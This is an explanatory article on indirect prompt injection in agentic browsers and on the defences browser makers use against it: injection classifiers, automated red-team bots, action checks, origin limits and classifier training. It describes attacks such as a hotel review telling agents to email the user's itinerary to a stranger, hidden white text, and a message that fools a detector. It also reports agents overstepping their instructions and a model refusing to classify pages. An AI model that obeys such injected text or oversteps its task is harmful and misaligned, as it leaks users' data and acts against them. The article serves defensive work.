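# Prompt-injection classifiers and automated red-team bots as defences for agentic browsers

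## Agentic browsers, injected instructions and the two defences

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, in which an AI model reads pages and clicks, types and navigates for the user. The user describes a task, such as finding a hotel or clearing an inbox, and the model works through it on live websites, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity offer one. The main new security problem for these products is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's own by planting instructions in content the agent reads. Browser makers' defences include injection classifiers, which are models that judge whether content contains an injected instruction, and red-team bots, which are automated attackers that makers run against their own agents to find weaknesses before outsiders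 do.

### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop. The browser captures the current page and passes it to the model, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model plans and writes out the next action, such as clicking a button, typing text or opening an address. The browser carries out the action, then captures the resulting page and passes it back. This continues until the model marks the task complete or returns control to the user. A long task can take dozens of turns, and nearly every turn brings in text that neither the user nor the browser's maker wrote.

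The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the words on the page as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark where the page text begins and ends and train the model to give it less weight, but nothing in the model's design forces it to treat one part as a command and another as information.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Willison (2022) compared prompt injection with SQL injection. If a program builds its database query by joining strings, an attacker can type a fragment of query language into a form field and the database will execute it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. One OpenAI model of the time already took "instruction" and "input" as separate fields, but attacks placed in the input still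 worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that the fix looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

### A hotel review with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon and recommend one. The agent opens the first hotel's page, notes the price and starts reading the guest reviews. One review, posted by an attacker, contains an instruction for AI agents to find the user's itinerary and email it to a stranger.

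On the next turn, the model's input contains two requests in plain English, one from the user and one from the review. If the model treats the review's request as part of its task, it opens the user's webmail without needing a password, because the user is already logged in. The agent finds the itinerary and sends it to a stranger, who then knows when the user's house will be empty. The agent then returns to the hotel page, finishes the comparison and gives the user a sensible recommendation.

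Ordinary browser security does little here. The same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading data on another, so a malicious script on the hotel's page couldn't read the webmail. But the agent has the user's access to every site the user can open. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warned that a compromised agent with no restrictions is in effect a way around Chrome's isolation between sites.

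### Where an attacker can write

Reviews suit attackers because they are free to post and appear on sites that users have good reason to trust. Adverts have a similar advantage because they often load in an iframe, which embeds one site's content in another site's page. An attacker can also build a malicious site, but then has to get agents to visit it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds emails and their attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and social media posts to the list.

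With email, the attacker can choose the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) distinguishes "passive" delivery, where the injection waits on a page until a model retrieves it, from "active" delivery, where the attacker sends it. OpenAI describes a hypothetical case in which the user asks only for a summary of unread mail, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward tax documents to the attacker. The agent reads that message as a normal part of the task.

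People often can't see the injected text. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of a vendor's email containing instructions in white text, which the agent processes like any other text even though the reader misses them. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also put an injection inside an image, for models that can read images, and described a two-stage version in which a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The two-stage version is harder to catch by scanning pages because the first page contains only the short injection.

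The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that only summarises pages can mislead its user, but a browser agent can forward private mail, send money, or edit and delete files in the cloud.

### The classifier, the bot and the layers around them

In the hotel case, an injection classifier scores the page, including the review. If the score is above a set threshold, the classifier flags the page and the browser intervenes, for example by blocking the agent's next action. Because the classifier runs while the user browses, it has very little time and may encounter text unlike anything in its training data.

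A red-team bot runs before and between releases in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment with mock websites and no real accounts. The bot writes an injection, plants it in a mock hotel page, lets the agent run and checks whether the agent sent out the mock itinerary. If it didn't, the bot revises the injection and tries again. A successful attack helps protect users only after engineers act on it, for example by retraining the agent, adding the attack to the classifier's training examples or tightening a rule elsewhere in the browser. OpenAI trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards the bot for attacks that work.

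When the classifier misses an injection, a user may lose something immediately, whereas a red-team bot can fail ten thousand times overnight and waste only computing time. However, the classifier is exposed to the attacks that people actually send, while the bot tests only those it manages to produce.

Both defences have had critics from the start. A classifier built on a language model reads the same hostile text as the agent, and Willison reproduced an early example in which the text included a message to the detector, which then reported no injection. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido says that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and that agents need much clearer boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions count. These are good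 reasons not to rely on a classifier and a bot alone, but weaker reasons to do without them, since a defence that stops most attacks still makes attacking harder.

Browser makers combine the two defences with other layers, and Chrome's design includes all four described here. Model training teaches the agent to ignore injections. Anthropic, for instance, rewards Claude in training for spotting injections in simulated web content and refusing to comply. Site limits confine the agent to the sites that the task needs, which would keep it out of the webmail in the hotel case. An action check uses a separate model that compares a proposed action with the user's request and can block it. This check has a fair chance of catching an email that the user didn't ask for. User confirmation makes the agent ask before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, but it works only if the user reads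 the question.

The layers can fail together. If the user had asked the agent to email the hotel comparison to a friend, both visiting the webmail site and sending a message would be legitimate, so the action check would have to detect that the recipient and the attachment were wrong.

Vendors tend to use "classifier" for action checks as well, which causes some confusion. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one classifier that checks incoming content for injections and another that checks every action before it runs. Only the first is an injection classifier in the sense used here.

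### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

Four numbers describe how well an injection classifier performs, and all four can be calculated from one count. In a test set of 1,000 pages, 100 of which contain an injection, a classifier might flag 90 of the 100 injected pages and 45 of the 900 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
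| All pages | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of injected pages that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. People often confuse the FPR with precision. In this test, the classifier flags only 5% of clean pages, but a third of the flagged pages are clean because the test has nine times as many clean pages as injected ones.

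F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 ÷ (0.67 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 pages would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 only 0.18.

F1 also depends on the share of test pages that contain injections, so comparing it across tests can be misleading. If the same classifier is tested on 10,000 pages, including the same 100 injections, recall is still 90% and the FPR still 5%, but 5% of the 9,900 clean pages is 495 false alarms. Precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26.

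The usual measure for the agent as a whole, with whatever defences are switched on, is the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal, and these two rates can differ widely. If a bot makes 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks and 100 of its 5,000 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 2%. If those successes fall in 20 different tasks, the ASR per task is 40%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rate it is and how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic states both for its browser extension. Its attacker gets 100 attempts per environment, and the published rate is a percentage of attacks. The attacker is also adaptive, meaning that it revises its attacks in response to how the agent or its defences behaved, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list of known injections.

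### From a GPT-3 trick to a product category

Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, when he wrote up examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to translate a text that contained an order to do something else, and the model followed the order. A paper led by Fábio Perez soon showed that such attacks could either hijack an application's goal or leak its hidden instructions. In these cases the attacker typed directly into the model. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead plant instructions in web pages or emails that an application would later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, among other systems.

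Browser agents became consumer products in 2025. Perplexity released a browser called Comet, and Brave, a rival browser company, found and disclosed a flaw in it. Anthropic began an invitation-only pilot of an extension, Claude for Chrome, on 26 August. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic with writing mostly about the risks, but two days earlier he had predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October (Reuters, *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas*, 2025). Its agent mode was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users. Within weeks, according to Nolan, researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the Atlas agent.

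The defences followed quickly. On 24 November, Anthropic announced better classifiers and a more robust model, and opened its extension to all Max subscribers. On 8 December, Google set out Chrome's design, which included a classifier that checks every page the agent sees and automated systems that generate malicious test sites. On 22 December, OpenAI described the automated attacker it had trained, along with a new version of the Atlas agent that had gone through adversarial training, in which the agent learns to ignore attacks by training on successful ones. Perplexity also released an injection classifier, BrowseSafe, late that year. But Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and OpenAI thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve it.

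Several product names in those announcements are now out of date. OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, so attack rates measured on it apply to a product that is no longer available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as its last day. Its agentic features moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that the app has a built-in browser and a separate one that runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which it recommends for tasks that need the user's existing logins.

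Claude for Chrome is now called Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome* (2025) records its expansion from the Max plan to all paid plans, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) announces its general release on those plans. Claude can now act in the browser without asking for approval each time, and an action check runs on every step. Anthropic has since added a browser to its Cowork desktop app, and that browser is separate from the user's own tabs and logins.

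Google's agent is called "auto browse". It launched in 2026 for subscribers to the two most expensive AI plans. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported its extension to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Comet has kept its name. In late November, Chen (2026) covered a lawsuit over its browsing-history setting in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. According to Hall in *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend*, smaller rivals on the Mac in August included Dia, Opera Neon and Aside.

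## Where to scan and what to do when a page is flagged

Each time an agent opens a page, the browser converts it into a form the model can read, a classifier scans it, the model plans an action, an action check reviews the plan, and the browser carries it out. Different evidence is available at each stage, so what a check can catch depends largely on where it runs.

### One page load, stage by stage

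In the Lisbon hotel task, a classifier can scan the HTML as soon as it arrives from the hotel's server. This scan includes text that no visitor would see, such as HTML comments and hidden form fields. But many sites use a script to load their reviews a moment later, and in that case the scan misses the injected review.

The browser gives the model a page view, which can be HTML, Markdown, a screenshot or an accessibility tree (the outline of text and controls that browsers build for screen readers). The choice of view changes what a scanner can find. An HTML comment normally disappears from the other three views. White text on a white background survives in Markdown but is invisible in a screenshot, and words inside a photo may appear only in the screenshot. It is safest to scan exactly what the agent will read, including every view if it reads more than one.

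A classifier that scans the page view receives the same content as the agent, but it can't predict what the agent will do with it. It has to judge a hotel review by its wording, even though hotel pages contain many legitimate instructions to click, call and book. If an injection works, it does so while the model is planning, and nothing outside the model shows this until the model proposes an action.

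The action check starts from that proposal. It can flag the attack without finding the injection, because comparing hotels doesn't require opening the user's webmail. It misses attacks that need no unusual action. For example, a review that gets the agent to recommend one hotel over the other two changes only the final answer, and every click along the way looks normal.

In the last step, the browser clicks or types on the live page, which may have changed since it was captured for the model. A check at this stage can compare the page with that capture, but it can't show whether the action was a good idea.

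### Scanning while the model plans

Suppose planning takes three seconds and a scan takes one. If the browser scans first and plans afterwards, each step takes four seconds, and a 40-step task takes 40 seconds longer. If the browser starts both together and holds the action until both have finished, each step still takes three seconds. The delay that a parallel scan adds to a step is

delay = max(0, scan time − planning time)

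so the user waits no longer as long as the scan finishes first.

The model reads the page before the classifier returns a verdict. The browser can hold back the agent's action, but the injected text stays in the model's input for the next turn unless the browser removes it. The browser also has to hold back the agent's final answer, or a biased hotel recommendation, for example, would still reach the user.

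A builder must also decide what happens when the scan is slow. If the browser runs the action before the scan finishes, attackers have a reason to build pages that take a long time to scan. If it keeps waiting, the same pages can stall the agent. For consequential actions, such as sending a message, stalling is clearly better than acting before the scan finishes.

### Chrome: a parallel classifier and an isolated critic

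Chrome uses the parallel arrangement. Its classifier checks each page while the planning model, a version of Google's Gemini, works out the next step. Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier judges to be a deliberate attempt to turn the model against the user's goal. Parker says the classifier runs in addition to Chrome's existing scans for ordinary scams.

After the planner proposes an action, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. The critic sees only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered page, so the text of the hotel review can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback and the planner tries again. If the failures continue, the planner can return control to the user.

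Because the critic is isolated from the page, it can't check there why an odd-looking action might be right. An attacker who has hijacked the planner may also be able to influence the critic indirectly, if the metadata it receives includes the address to open or the text to type. Those fields still give the attacker far less room than a whole page of prose.

Chrome limits the agent's access to sites using what Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is, roughly, one website. For each task, a gating function that is never exposed to untrusted web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets, read-only and read-writable. The agent may read origins in both sets, but may click and type only on the read-writable ones. It can pass data from either set only to read-writable origins.

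In the hotel case, the webmail site would be in neither set, so a variant of the critic would have to approve it as relevant to comparing hotels before the agent could open it. The same check applies when a page navigates to a new origin by itself. Because an attacker can send private data out inside a web address, a fixed rule limits model-written addresses to known, public ones.

The first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. The division between reading and writing therefore describes Chrome's plan as of December 2025, and parts of it may not have been running at launch.

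Some actions require the user's approval regardless of the models' output. Chrome asks before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with Google's password manager. The model can't read the stored passwords directly. Chrome also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same combination of critic, origin limits and human approval for auto browse. Chrome's history now labels background pages that the agent visited, which should help in reconstructing an incident.

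### Claude in Chrome: a warning, then an action check

Anthropic's extension gives the model more discretion over how to handle flagged content. Web content reaches Claude as tool results, the output returned when the model calls a tool to read a page or open an email. Trained detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan these results for likely injections. When a probe finds one, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user before acting.

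The extension's action check then reviews steps such as opening a new site or typing into a page. Anthropic says this check uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the probe in auto mode adds its warning before the result reaches the agent, and that the action check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

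Anthropic removes tool results from the check's input because hostile text enters through them. It also removes Claude's own prose, so that a hijacked or overeager agent can't use it to justify its actions. When Anthropic put both back, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

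The check runs in two stages. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons through the case only if the first blocks the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

That improvement also let more unsafe actions through. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the share that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it rose from 6.6% to 17%. The synthetic set more closely resembles an injection attack, but all of these figures come from programming actions and may not carry over to a browser.

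Delegating part of a job to a subagent needs its own check, because the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and anything requested in it looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction before sending it. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

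In the browser, the action check is less isolated than this. Anthropic notes on its safety page for the extension that the automated check can see the latest screenshot. This is likely because a click at a pair of screen coordinates can't be interpreted without seeing what is there. But words visible on the hotel's page can then reach the model that is supposed to judge the action independently, which Chrome's critic is designed to avoid.

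### BrowseSafe: replacing what the tool returned

Perplexity's design treats the output of certain tools as untrusted and focuses on cleaning it up. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers first mark every tool that could return text from an outsider. These include tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files, but generally not tools that only compute. Every call to a marked tool triggers a scan.

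The system removes any AI-written additions, such as a summary, and scans the raw content, because an injection may already have influenced the summary or the summarising model may have dropped the suspicious passage. If the content is too long for the classifier, the system splits it into chunks that don't overlap and scores them in parallel. It flags the whole document if any chunk is flagged.

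Flagging a page when any of its chunks is flagged is cautious, but it makes false alarms more likely on long pages. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks and its errors are independent, a clean page of ten chunks has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of being flagged. Chunking can also hide an attack whose parts look harmless on their own. Zhang and colleagues give the example of text in a page's footer that works together with code at the top, and leave that problem to future research.

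Pages with borderline scores go to a slower reasoning model. If that model clears the page, the system can still check the agent's next tool call more strictly than usual because of the initial doubt. Zhang and colleagues expected this to help but had not measured by how much.

When the verdict is malicious, the system replaces the offending tool call with a placeholder that explains what happened. Without the explanation, the agent might assume the page had failed to load and try again. The placeholder omits details of the attack, partly because the agent could follow the injected instructions while describing them to the user, and partly because an attacker could use the description to improve the next attempt.

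The paper describes the timing of classification in two ways. In its overview, the system processes what the browser returns before handing it to the agent. In its account of trust boundaries, classification runs in parallel with the model's planning to hide the delay. Anyone copying the design has to choose between them. Classifying first means the model never reads a page that the classifier catches, but if the two run in parallel, the model may already have started reading it, and the system has to discard the plan along with the page.

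### Choosing a response

The three designs use different responses to a flag, and each response fails differently.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Result if the injection is real |
|---|---|---|
| Block the page | The user loses a legitimate page and perhaps the whole task | The agent is safe from that page but loses its useful content |
| Replace it with a notice | The agent loses the page but can continue elsewhere and tell the user | As above, with a better chance of finishing the task |
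| Warn the model | Some extra caution, perhaps an unnecessary question | The injection stays in the model's input and may still work |
| Hold the action | A retry or a short wait | That action doesn't run, but the injected text may prompt another |
| Ask the user | An interruption, and less attention to the next one | The attack stops only if the user spots the problem and refuses |

Removing a flagged page gives the strongest protection, but attackers can exploit this even when the classifier is right. A hotelier could post an obvious injection in a competitor's reviews to make agents skip that hotel. If the system removes the whole page whenever one chunk is flagged, a single review would be enough. Removing only the flagged passage would reduce this problem but might leave part of the attack behind.

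A warning does the least harm when the alarm is false, so it suits a classifier that raises many false alarms. But it may not change what the model does. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen models to classify attacked pages and, in a separate run, to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. The models received no warning during the task, so this isn't a direct test of warnings, but it shows that a model able to recognise an injection may still obey it.

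Anthropic's results suggest that a warning alone does little. On its current test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the probes available in November 2025. Both the model and the probes have improved since, but builders shouldn't rely on a warning without also checking the agent's actions.

Holding an action is tolerable if the agent can recover. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Recovery matters even when false blocks are rare. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, about 18% of 50-action tasks will hit at least one. Ending the task each time would make the product very frustrating, but users usually don't notice a retry.

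The browser extension behaves similarly in "Automatically approve" mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, when an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user must again approve each step. "Skip all approvals" mode has no automatic check on Claude's actions, so there is no such check to catch an injection that gets past the probes and the model's training.

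Asking the user should be a last resort, because Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after enough permission prompts. Claude Code's users accept 93% of them, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts presumably concern harmless actions. A useful question states the consequence, such as "Send your itinerary to this address?", and appears rarely enough that the user still reads it.

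The classifier's threshold should also depend on the response to a flagged page. Zhang and colleagues evaluated BrowseSafe at a 1% false-positive rate, but suggest that systems with less disruptive interventions could accept 5% or 10% and catch many more attacks. A sensible arrangement is to warn the model at a moderate score, replace the page at a high one, and in both cases hold consequential actions until the action check approves them.

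### Late content, frames, images and mismatched text

A browser that scans each address only once will miss text that loads after the scan, such as reviews that appear when the agent scrolls. Scanning each new capture of the page fixes this.

The second is a page that changes after the agent reads it but before the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on the Forbes homepage, where an advert loads late and covers the spot the agent has decided to click, so the click lands on the advert. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks one state and acts on another. A hostile site can cause it on purpose, for instance by raising a price after the agent has confirmed that it is within the user's budget.

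A page can change while the agent is planning a click, so that the click lands on something the model didn't intend. An injection classifier can't detect this attack because it involves no injected instruction. An action check may not help either, since it approves the click that the model intended. Jiang and colleagues found this weakness across ten open-source agents. Their fix records changes to the page's structure and layout during planning and checks them just before the action runs. If something relevant has changed, the browser cancels the action and notifies the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from the seconds that planning takes to roughly a tenth of a second, which makes the attack much harder to time but still possible.

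A scanner that reads only the main document can miss an advert in an embedded frame, even though a screenshot of the page includes it. Chrome's design hides frames from unrelated origins, so the model never receives the advert. Hiding frames can't help with the hotel review, which is part of the hotel's own page. Browsers that show frames to the agent need to scan each one.

A classifier that reads only HTML leaves a serious gap in the defences of an agent that navigates by screenshot. BrowseSafe handles only text, and a model that does well on text may do badly on images. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78 on its best text view to 38 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83 to 79. A small detector trained on screenshots reached 93, so the weakness is fixable.

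Even when every view contains the complete injection, the format affects whether a classifier detects it. Chen and colleagues found that recall on Markdown was about 14 to 16 points lower for three types of attack, including ones that give the agent a false role, but only 4 points lower for blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74% of attacks in its best single text view and 88% when a flag in any of the three views counted. Scanning several views therefore catches more attacks, but it also creates more chances to flag a clean page by mistake.

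The scanned text can also differ from what the agent reads if the website sends each a different version of the page. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, identifying themselves sometimes as an AI agent and sometimes as an ordinary browser. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites changed their content for AI agents, but 2.9% also did so for an unknown bot, and most of the changes were things like shorter versions of the page. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's version. Three served documentation or a preamble to it, and the fourth, a news publisher, showed agents text sponsored by a bank.

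The risk that a site will serve an agent a different page from the one it serves a browser is small at present. It is smaller still for an agent that works inside the user's own browser and doesn't identify itself as an agent. It matters more when a server fetches pages under an agent's name, or when a security service downloads its own copy to scan. The classifier should scan the copy that the agent received. Chen, Chen and Karray also suggest fetching the page as a browser and flagging any text that appears only in the agent's version.

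## Building a classifier fast enough to run on every page

A classifier that runs while the model plans has a few seconds per step before the user notices a delay. It also has to use little compute, because a 40-step task needs at least 40 scans, nearly all of harmless pages. Builders can choose between small text encoders, prompted frontier models, fine-tuned language models, screenshot classifiers, and guards that read the user's task as well as the page.

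### Small text encoders

An encoder is fast because it reads a piece of text and outputs a score without writing any text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two versions, named for their 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These counts exclude the table that turns words into numbers, so the models need more memory than their names suggest. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, lists them at 71 million and 279 million parameters. In the tests for *BrowseSafe*, both took 0.19 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a browser could plausibly run one on the user's laptop.

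Recall is weak. The larger version flagged only 22% of the injected web pages in those tests. Liu measured 69% recall, at a false-positive rate of 1%, on one set of short outputs from agents' tools. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap, but Liu's results suggest the main cause is the form of the training text.

The clearest evidence comes from PIGuard, another small classifier. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a public collection, but only as short, standalone prompts. Liu hid all 62 in product names inside an online shop's records. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had trained on and 56% of the ones it hadn't, so training on the wording didn't help when the attacks appeared in a different context. Horizon-Labs, an encoder trained on agent-style inputs, did far better on the same records. Anyone putting a small encoder in a browser should therefore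 fine-tune it on the page views the agent reads.

### Prompted frontier models

Instead of training a classifier, a builder can give a large general model the page and a written policy and ask it to classify the page. These models handle unfamiliar attacks better, but they're a poor choice for scanning every page.

Frontier models are slow and expensive to run on every page. In the *BrowseSafe* tests of late 2025, GPT-5 took around 2 seconds per page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36. Chen and colleagues put the price of scanning with frontier models at $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 pages, or $0.76 to $7.22 for a 40-page task. Even the most accurate of these models wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven.

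Some models also refuse to classify pages. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. If the browser treats a refusal as a flag, refusals alone would cause it to flag 18% of clean pages. Builders also can't adjust the detection threshold of a model that answers only yes or no.

Frontier models are more useful for preparing training data, where no user is waiting for the result. Chen and colleagues had three frontier models judge each captured page twice to find real injections, and kept the pages that received at least four of the six votes.

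### BrowseSafe: fine-tuning a larger language model

For BrowseSafe, Perplexity fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that runs much faster than its size suggests because it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. After one pass through about 11,000 training pages, the model classified a page in under a second and had a higher F1 than any of the prompted models in the same tests.

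When Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues trained their models on basic attacks alone, the models memorised attack vocabulary and did badly on realistic attacks. The team then added hard negatives, which are harmless passages built to resemble attacks. Real pages are full of hidden form fields, code comments and instructions to the reader, and if these appear only in the attacked examples, a classifier can learn to flag them instead of the attacks.

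They also retrained the model with parts of the data held out. F1 was 0.91 on the standard split, 0.94 on websites absent from training, 0.86 on new types of attack, and 0.79 when the injection was in a type of location never used for injections in training, such as a table cell or a hidden field. For a builder, covering every place an attacker can write is therefore more urgent than collecting more websites.

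BrowseSafe handles long pages by scoring chunks of them in parallel. With enough GPUs, the user waits about as long as one chunk takes to score, though the total computation still grows with page length. BrowseSafe doesn't split pages during training, and its published scores come from whole pages of up to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so those scores are weak evidence of how well it judges a single chunk.

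### BrowseSafe-Guard: learning from pairs of pages

In October 2026 Perplexity's researchers published a much smaller successor, BrowseSafe-Guard. It has two classifiers of 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. Both are built from the open model Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a new final layer that outputs a single score.

The main change is in the training data, where each example is a pair of pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read. The researchers kept the injected text unchanged, rewrote the page around it to remove private details, and made a copy without the injection. In the hotel case, both pages would have the same prices, "Book now" button and guest reviews, but only one would also have the review addressed to AI agents.

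Without pairs, a classifier could score well by recognising the type of page instead of the attack, for example if most attacked pages in the training set were forums and most clean ones were shops. In the 29,500 training pairs built this way, a page's topic and layout don't indicate whether it contains an attack.

For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean twin x⁻, where f is the classifier's score, training minimises this loss:

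L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The part in square brackets is ordinary classification. A score above zero means "probably injected" and a score below zero means "probably clean". Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that is close to zero when the score is far from zero on the correct side, and grows as the score moves further to the wrong side.

The last term looks at the gap between the twins. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and close to z when z is well above it. The penalty therefore shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above its twin's, and becomes small once the gap is comfortably larger than the margin m. The weight λ sets how much this term counts. For the text classifier, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. Some invented scores show how the two parts work together:

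| Attacked page | Clean twin | Classification part | Pair part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the classifier gives both pages the same score, so it is reacting to something they share, perhaps the "Book now" button. The pair part of the loss penalises this heavily. In the second row, the gap between the scores is large enough, but the clean page still scores above zero and would set off a false alarm. The loss needs the classification part too because the browser never has a clean twin to compare with, so each score has to be right by itself. In the third row, the classifier gets both pages right, but the loss isn't zero because the scores could be more confident.

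Chen and colleagues don't report a version trained without the pair term, so it's hard to say how much of the classifier's accuracy comes from that term and how much from the tens of thousands of realistic examples.

### Cutting a long page into windows

During training, the text classifier sees a passage centred on the injection and the matching passage from the clean twin. In use, nobody knows where an injection might be. The classifier therefore scores the page through a series of overlapping windows, each 512 tokens long, and the highest window score becomes the score for the page:

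s(x) = max f(w), over all windows w

Overlapping windows can keep an injection whole when separate chunks would split it. Suppose a 60-token injection starts at token 490. Separate 512-token chunks would put its first 22 tokens in one chunk and the other 38 in the next, and both parts might look harmless. If a new 512-token window starts every 256 tokens, the window from 256 to 767 contains the whole injection. The overlap adds computation, because a 2,000-token page needs seven windows instead of four chunks.

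Taking the maximum lets one strong signal flag a page, however much harmless text surrounds it, but a single mistake can also flag a clean page. By the same calculation as for BrowseSafe's chunks, a 0.2% chance of error per clean window would give a page of 100 windows, or about 26,000 tokens, an 18% chance of a false alarm.

The real increase should be smaller, because neighbouring windows share text and the classifier tends to make the same mistakes on them. But long pages are still more likely to trigger false alarms, so a builder who measures false alarms only on short passages will underestimate how often they occur on long pages. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold for each page view using the scores of whole pages, so their thresholds account for the effect of many windows.

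### What a scan costs

On one GPU, the text classifier takes 81 milliseconds for a page in Markdown, 144 for an accessibility tree and 213 for HTML. HTML is probably slowest because its markup adds tokens, which gives the classifier more windows to process. If the model takes three seconds to plan, a scan run in parallel finishes long before it does.

At this speed, a builder may not need to run the scan in parallel. Scanning every HTML page before the model reads it would add about 8.5 seconds to a 40-step task, or a little over 3 seconds with Markdown. The model would then never read a page that the classifier had flagged, which seems worth the delay for most tasks.

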